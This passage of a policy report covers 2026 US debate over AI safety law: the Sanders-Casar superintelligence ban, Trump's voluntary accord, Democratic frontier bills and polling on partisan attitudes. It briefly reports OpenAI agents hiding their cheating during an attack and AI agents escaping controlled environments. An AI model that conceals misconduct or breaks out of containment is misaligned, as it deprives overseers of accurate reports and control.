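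The sponsors changed their definition during those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that wrote, translated and programmed about as well as most people might already have qualified. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduced as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains". They don't specify in the release whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, which could change by years when an AI would meet the definition.

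Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This second test is based on how dangerous a system is rather than how broadly intelligent it is. Regulators might still find it very hard to apply, since they would have to judge, without a real attempt to observe, whether a system could overthrow a government.

The bill would have the following main effects:

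- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Work on advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules.
- After that, developers would submit plans before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public.
- A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", meaning a court could force it to dissolve, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.
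- The government would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

In their summaries, Sanders and Casar set no end date for the pause, which would last until the new department had hired staff and written rules. The maximum prison term would be twice as long as the FRONTIER Act's, and they compared it to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

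Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This less prominent provision might matter sooner than the ban itself, because its prohibition on deceptive systems, read literally, could cover models that companies have already built. OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

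Some people who build AI supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave the sponsors credit but wanted "a more measured approach". In a note to clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring described support for banning superintelligence as bipartisan, but it named only Sanders and three Democrats as supporters. None of the reports on the bill mentioned a Republican sponsor.

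### Republicans who disagreed with Trump

Thom Tillis, the North Carolina senator who wanted the industry to write its own rules first, rejected Trump's use of the word "hoax". Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up.

Neither man had much to fear from Republican primary voters that fall. Tillis was retiring, and Rogers had already won his nomination and needed support from independents in a swing state. Their statements show that prominent Republicans could accept the warnings, but not that most Republicans in Congress could safely say so.

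Rogers lost the Michigan race in November to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wanted to ban superintelligence. Both candidates favored some kind of slowdown, so the result is weak evidence of whether that position loses a Republican votes.

Some House Republicans supported action without contradicting the president. In September, ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

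### A voluntary accord and a new name for AI

The meeting Johnson had wanted produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

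Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead federal AI policy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Obernolte and Trahan had proposed compulsory audits in July. The administration had moved toward one of the main ideas in the FRONTIER Act, but without the registration, penalties and licensed inspectors that would have given the audits legal force, so a company that ignored the deadline would risk angering Trump but would not be fined.

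By then Trump was calling the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI. He had told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". In the same speech he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The new name made the disagreement harder for voters to follow, because Trump and Sanders were partly using it to mean different things. When Trump later wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", he was apparently praising the whole industry, including data centers that bring money to the states. Sanders used the word to mean a machine that people could not control. In his press release, Casar used the confusion against Trump, warning that superintelligence could kill countless people and adding that "Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it".

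The accord narrowed the gap between the parties, since both now wanted outsiders to check the largest developers, but they still disagreed about legislation. Trump had obtained promises that he and the companies could abandon at any time, while many Democrats wanted legal duties that would outlast his presidency. In November several Democrats were still calling for a pause or a ban.

### What voters decided on 3 November

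Democrats won both chambers of Congress by wide margins. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

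That poll asked about AI and data centers together, but people's concerns about the two can differ. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributed the backlash against data centers to higher electricity bills, noise and other local effects, as well as to AI in general. Someone who fears losing control of AI may live hundreds of miles from the nearest data center, and blocking one in Michigan does not stop a company from training the same model in another state.

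Some candidates did connect data centers with AI safety. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign around opposing a local data center and also called for a pause in AI development. Trump connected the issues too, by accusing critics of data centers and critics of AI development of being part of one conspiracy. This may have encouraged people who cared about only one issue to see both as the same cause.

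Trump took complaints about electricity prices more seriously than warnings of catastrophe. He asked technology companies, utilities and governors to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge", and he ordered data centers to pay energy dividends to nearby communities. Congress was also less divided over electricity prices. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect customers from some of the costs of powering data centers. No frontier-safety bill had attracted comparable support in a vote, although some senators may have supported this one because of the permitting changes.

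The local votes therefore show that many Americans wanted limits on the AI industry, but they are poor evidence of support for testing frontier models. Members of Congress might still treat the votes as a reason to pass safety rules.

### What Democrats proposed after the election

The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona representative, said the party's first priority in January should be to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Casar agreed. Jon Ossoff, who had just won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, criticized "the titans of Silicon Valley" in his victory speech, according to MeriTalk.

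El-Sayed's own plan would also prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones with little human help. Khanna planned a bill to ban models capable of it until federal safeguards existed, with criminal penalties for employees who deployed unauthorized systems. Other Democrats wanted less restrictive measures. Scott Wiener, who wrote several California AI laws and was now a representative-elect, proposed safety standards that independent experts would verify, and Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report incidents promptly. Texas senator-elect James Talarico emphasized chip export controls and training for workers who might lose their jobs.

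Pramila Jayapal of Washington State had published one of the broadest plans on 1 October. Under it, any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve a charter (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The company would have to give a union representative a seat on its board and could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The plan also includes government safety tests for high-risk systems. If the pattern that Jacobson and colleagues found in the states holds in Congress, Republicans who might accept the tests would be unlikely to accept the labor provisions attached to them.

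By 4 December, Democrats had also produced three more detailed proposals for frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Rules for release | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards | Celeste Maloy of Utah |
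| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Obernolte in talks but not a sponsor |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. Amodei had asked the industry in September to coordinate the pace of development. The bill, written by Maloy and her Democratic co-authors, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, would give the government legal power over that pace. It would also make CAISI, which depends on companies' cooperation for its tests, a regulator that could give them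 orders.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

The MONITOR Act, a Democratic bill from Adam Schiff, would require licenses for the most advanced models under published rules. The June order had ruled out compulsory licensing, but the Trump administration had shown with Fable 5 that it could keep a model from users when it wanted to. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would formalize what the administration was already doing.

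### Possible Republican partners

Maloy is only one House member, but her support for the SAFE AI Act is a better sign of cooperation than general statements of concern, because the proposal is stricter in several ways than the FRONTIER Act was in July. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. The caucus had more than two dozen House members and planned to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunctioned.

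Moran argued in December that Republicans who wanted to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, which will put him in a better position to promote his and Moran's bill in January. Broadband Breakfast reported that he hoped to pass it before the old Congress ended.

Other Republicans may agree to narrower measures. Hawley wants people to be able to sue AI developers and operators. Andrew Garbarino of New York supports using advanced AI to find software flaws before adversaries do. These goals fit the liability and security arguments that Republicans already accept, though Garbarino's would not limit what developers can build. Jace Yarbrough, a newly elected Texas Republican, stressed American leadership and winning the race with China.

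State laws will probably be harder to agree on. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden stronger state laws, and many Republicans and companies wanted that provision most. None of the three Democratic proposals includes it, and Lieu said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more states, which gives them more opportunities to pass stronger laws and gives companies more reason to seek protection from them.

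### What a president's veto leaves possible

Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but no frontier-safety bill has attracted nearly enough Republicans to override a veto. The veto also limits Republicans who favor safety rules. Maloy, for example, could help write a bill that passed both chambers and then have to choose between supporting it and supporting Trump. Basu expected meaningful federal regulation to remain unlikely until early 2029.

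The Cato Institute welcomed this, arguing that the veto would stop heavy regulation and leave room for narrow laws. Its suggestions included clearer rules on who is liable when a company's AI agent causes harm during development, and a national standard for reporting data centers' energy and water use. Trump might sign either more readily than a licensing system. He has wanted a law overriding state AI rules since 2025 and would have an even stronger reason to sign one, but Democrats have little reason to support it without strict federal standards in return.

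If Trump did sign a strong bill, his officials would enforce it. All three Democratic proposals would increase the power of the Commerce Department. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of its secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced the department's decisions about chips. Democrats could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring the court approval that Cato recommends.

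Hearings and subpoenas do not need the president's signature, so Democrats can use them from January. Democrats promised to investigate AI companies' handling of safety incidents, federal surveillance and chip sales to China. Republicans may join some of this work. When Jensen Huang testified about the Nvidia scandal in early December, members of both parties attacked him, and Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness".

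Democrats had not decided who would lead the inquiries into AI itself. Jeffries, who was set to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to keep the subject for themselves. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he wanted one. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, urged the new majority to question companies in public rather than in private forums like the nine Schumer held in 2023.

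## How Republican and Democratic voters changed, 2021 to 2026

When the Republican platform condemned Biden's order in 2024, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters were. Two years later, this had reversed. The change is clearest in a question that Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked every year since 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party.

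| Year | More concerned: Rep. | More concerned: Dem. | Equally both: Rep. | Equally both: Dem. | More excited: Rep. | More excited: Dem. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 40% | 48% | 14% | 21% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 41% | 50% | 13% | 19% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 31% | 40% | 9% | 12% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 35% | 42% | 10% | 12% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 39% | 39% | 11% | 10% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 9% |

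Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by almost the same amount in both parties, 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. All of that rise came after the 2022 survey, as ChatGPT and similar products were reaching a mass audience. Between 2023 and 2026, Republican concern fell by 10 points and Democratic concern rose by 10, which left the national figure unchanged at 52 percent.

In 2026, more than a year after Vance's speech in Paris, only 10 percent of Republicans were more excited than concerned about AI, one point more than in 2023. Nearly all the change in Republicans' answers was toward being equally concerned and excited.

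In 2024, 55 percent of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, nine points more than Democrats. The Republicans who drafted the platform were therefore not responding to enthusiasm for AI among their voters. But a voter could share that concern and still support the repeal of Biden's order. AI in daily life might mean a bank's chatbot or help with a child's homework, and a Republican who disliked these uses might have disliked federal agencies even more.

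Most of the change since 2023 was among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern about AI rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats, who had been no more worried than other Democrats in 2023. It fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderates in either party or among the smaller groups of conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans.

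Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found a similar rise in worry on the left. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. The share rose by 13 points among liberals and 10 among Democrats.

### Questions closer to catastrophic risk

Several independent polls in 2026 covered the pace of AI, its dangers or its regulation, but their questions differed considerably.

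The Associated Press and NORC, a research center, polled American adults on 24–28 September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay and Trump's "hoax" posts. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, rather than too slowly or at about the right pace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers.

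YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 45 percent of independents considered the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. That share was closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'.

A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News on 15–18 May. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 percent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Voters also had to choose whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation, and whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently.

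The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in February and March whether AI's effect on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative. Its sample of 1,330 adult citizens included 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points | Labow |
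| The United States should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 points | Balara |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Rules should protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points | Balara |
| Keeping AI under human control is extremely or very important | About 80% | About 80% | None or small | Labow |

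The gaps of more than 20 points are too large to be due to chance, but the six-point gap in the Fox News poll could be, since each party made up less than half of a sample of about 1,000.

The AP-NORC results are especially useful because the same people answered both questions in the same week. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast, but the parties agreed about human control. They agreed partly because respondents could call every goal very important without giving anything up, and because no leader in either party has argued for AI that people can't control. A Republican who thinks the danger is remote could still call human control very important, so agreement on the goal doesn't show that the parties equally fear losing control.

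YouGov's figure of 29 percent for Republicans counts only those who called AI's risks "very serious" and leaves out those who called them somewhat serious. The question also did not specify which risks, so some of the 53 percent of Democrats who answered "very serious" may have been thinking about jobs or fake videos.

In Politico's September poll, 63 percent of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). They were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on keeping the lead over China. Goddard gives no party figures for belief in extinction, so it's unclear from his summary whether those voters doubted the danger or accepted it but thought losing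 to China was worse. An advocacy group's poll in July 2023 had found no party difference, with three in four Democrats and Republicans saying AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

Fox News also mentioned China in its December 2025 poll, but the result was much more one-sided. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and only two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording probably explains the difference. Politico made people consider that caution might lose the country its lead, which Fox News did not mention when it offered caution and staying ahead as the two options.

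### Four attitudes that polls can confuse

These polls measured at least four different things: general unease about AI, belief that it could cause a catastrophe, support for a rule, and trust in whoever would enforce the rule. A person can easily hold some of these views and not others, so she may look like a supporter of AI safety in one poll and an opponent in the next.

Suppose a Republican voter hates the automated system at her clinic, doubts that machines will ever escape human control, thinks AI companies should have to test their products, and trusts Trump's officials to supervise them. Pew would count her as concerned, but YouGov might not if she thought the risks were only moderate. Fox News would count her among those who put the public before innovation. A Democrat might agree with her about the clinic and the tests but not trust Trump's officials at all.

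These attitudes also differ by age. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried than those over 60, and in the December Fox News poll they were more likely to want a slower pace. Yet in Fox News's May poll, only 69 percent of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and over. Young voters were also less likely to put protecting the public ahead of innovation; 66 percent did, compared with 88 percent of the older group.

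### Trust changed sides with the presidency

The parties reversed most clearly on trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Biden was president, with answers from a survey of 17–23 February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Rep., 2024 | Rep., 2026 | Dem., 2024 | Dem., 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
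| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Over two years, distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine points among Republicans. Most Republicans still lacked confidence in the government, even though their party controlled it.

Democrats had begun to distrust the government's handling of AI by the spring of 2025, two months after Trump took office. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 3,605 adults, conducted on 24–30 March 2025, in which 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had a lot or some trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had lost faith only in American regulators, as 54 percent of them trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans. These figures are not directly comparable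 with those from 2024 and 2026 because the questions were worded differently.

National averages also hide this reversal. Fox News found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, much the same as in its polls since 2023. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 13–15 May, two-thirds of Americans thought the government probably or certainly would not ensure that people used AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents held that view, while Republicans were divided.

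Losing trust in the government did not make people want less regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many Democrats evidently wanted more regulation from a government they did not expect to do it well. They might therefore prefer a law that relies on independent auditors, courts or states to one that gives more discretion to Trump's commerce secretary. Few voters of any kind wanted the president in charge. In the December Fox News poll, 11 percent would have left oversight mainly to the president, compared with 28 percent for the tech industry, 26 percent for the states and 24 percent for Congress.

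### OpenAI moved right in the ratings and Anthropic did not

Opinions of AI companies changed in a similar way. The Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in the country. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by 2026. The gap also grew in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Thirty-five percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, so the newspaper's conclusion that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of such companies goes well beyond its own figures.

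Anthropic was in the poll for the first time and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Republicans' and Democrats' scores for Anthropic differed by just one point, although Trump had called the company "radical left" in February, three months before the ratings were published. This was his most explicit attack on an AI company, and a larger gap would be expected if Republicans were taking their opinion of AI companies from him. However, some of the interviews may have taken place before the attack, and many people who rated Anthropic may not have heard of the dispute. There is also no earlier score to show whether the company had been more popular with Republicans before the attack.

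### Neither party owned the issue

Neither party had a clear lead in 2026 polls on which would handle AI better, which is some evidence that voters had not come to think of AI safety as a Democratic cause. In April, Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead by 51 percent to 46 percent. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a September New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 42 percent to 40 percent. Both leads were within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the September poll on which Republicans had any lead.

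The two polls gave people little room to reject both parties, but the AP-NORC poll allowed it. About four in ten Americans said they trusted neither party on AI, while nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few of them seem to have concluded that the Democrats would do better. That is understandable, since Democrats were still arguing over whether to license AI, pause it or ban its most advanced forms.

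### What the exit polls measured

In a November NBC News poll, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to MeriTalk. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that only 23 percent of all voters chose "crucial" and that 76 percent would oppose a new data center in their community.

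The 26-point gap is the largest between the parties in any of these independent polls, but it measures how much AI mattered to people's votes, not what they thought of it. A Republican who voted on the price of gas would count as someone for whom AI was a minor factor, whether he opposed data centers or loved AI. People may also decide what mattered to them partly after choosing a candidate. A Democrat who heard her party's nominee attack data centers for months could easily tell an interviewer that the issue was important, even if she would have voted for him anyway.

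CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) supports that reading. In its exit poll, most Republicans also opposed having a data center in their community but voted mainly for Republican candidates. Pre-election polling had also been mixed on how much the issue would matter to voters. For example, The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that a Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy as a concern.

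In the CBS News poll, most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters opposed a local data center, while voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stood for a fear of losing jobs and livelihoods, as well as higher energy prices. He had an interest in reading the result as a vote about AI, but the CBS figures are consistent with his view.

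### Party cues, the presidency or jobs

There is some evidence that voters followed party cues. The people whose concern changed were those with strong ideological views, who usually pay more attention to politics than moderates do. Voters in the two parties also differed most in 2026 on questions where leaders had taken sides. Trump and Johnson opposed slowing AI down and warned about China, and Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to say AI was moving too fast or to want international coordination. The parties agreed on human control, which no leader had spoken against.

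The timing fits less well with the idea that voters followed their party leaders. Republican concern barely moved between the Pew surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, from 50 to 49 percent, even though Sacks and Krishnan tied safety advocates to the left and Trump attacked Anthropic in that period. Most of the decline came earlier, including four points between 2023 and 2024, while Biden was still president, though a change that small could be partly due to chance. Democratic concern rose by five points in each of the last two years without a single clear cue from Democratic leaders. Republicans also rejected local data centers although Trump championed data centers, but they may want them built elsewhere.

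The party gaps in the September polls were much larger than the seven points Pew found in June, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that Trump's "hoax" posts had an effect. The December Fox News poll had found Democrats more inclined than Republicans to want a slower pace nine months before the posts. To measure the effect of the posts, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after them.

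A simpler explanation is that people worry more about a technology when the other party is in charge of it. This is the best explanation for the 20-point rise in Democratic distrust of the government, because the most obvious change was who ran the government. It also fits Pew's series, in which Republicans were the more concerned party in every survey under Biden and Democrats were in 2026 under Trump. It is less helpful in explaining why a change of president would alter how people feel about AI in daily life. One possible reason is that Democrats came to see AI companies as Trump's allies, which would also help explain OpenAI's ratings.

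The share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the Republican share hardly changed, going from 70 to 68 percent. If news about layoffs caused the Democratic increase, Republicans may have reacted less because more of them already expected job losses. They may also have had less to lose, since Democrats do better among young voters, who are more worried about entry-level work. In the Axios Harris poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Fear for jobs may therefore explain part of the rise in Democratic concern, but it can't explain why Republican concern fell.

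Data centers are the weakest explanation for the change in Pew's series. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, Democrats united around the issue only about a year before the election. The parties were already level by then. Most voters in both parties also share the grievance over data centers, so it can't easily have pushed the parties in opposite directions. It may have done more to make AI important to Democrats than to make them dislike it.

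### What repeated surveys leave open

Party membership changes between Pew's annual surveys, which can shift each party's figures even if nobody changes their mind about AI. If 59 of 100 Republicans and 46 of 100 Democrats were mainly concerned about AI, and ten of the concerned Republicans became Democrats, the concerned share would fall to 54 percent among the remaining Republicans and rise to 51 percent among Democrats. Those shifts are about half the size of the real change in each party since 2023. It is unlikely that so many concerned Republicans switched parties and so few unconcerned ones did, but some switching of this kind probably contributed.

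The same problem affects the finding about liberals and conservatives. A Democrat who grew angry at technology companies might have started calling herself liberal instead of moderate, which would have raised the figure for liberals even if she was already worried. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could in principle check how individual respondents' answers changed.

Trump's inauguration, his orders on AI and Vance's speech all came within a few weeks of one another, between Pew's surveys of 2024 and June 2025, so a yearly survey can't separate their effects. A Democratic president after 2028 would provide a better test. If Republican concern rose again then, while Republican leaders went on praising AI, that would suggest voters had been reacting more to who held power than to what their leaders said about the technology.
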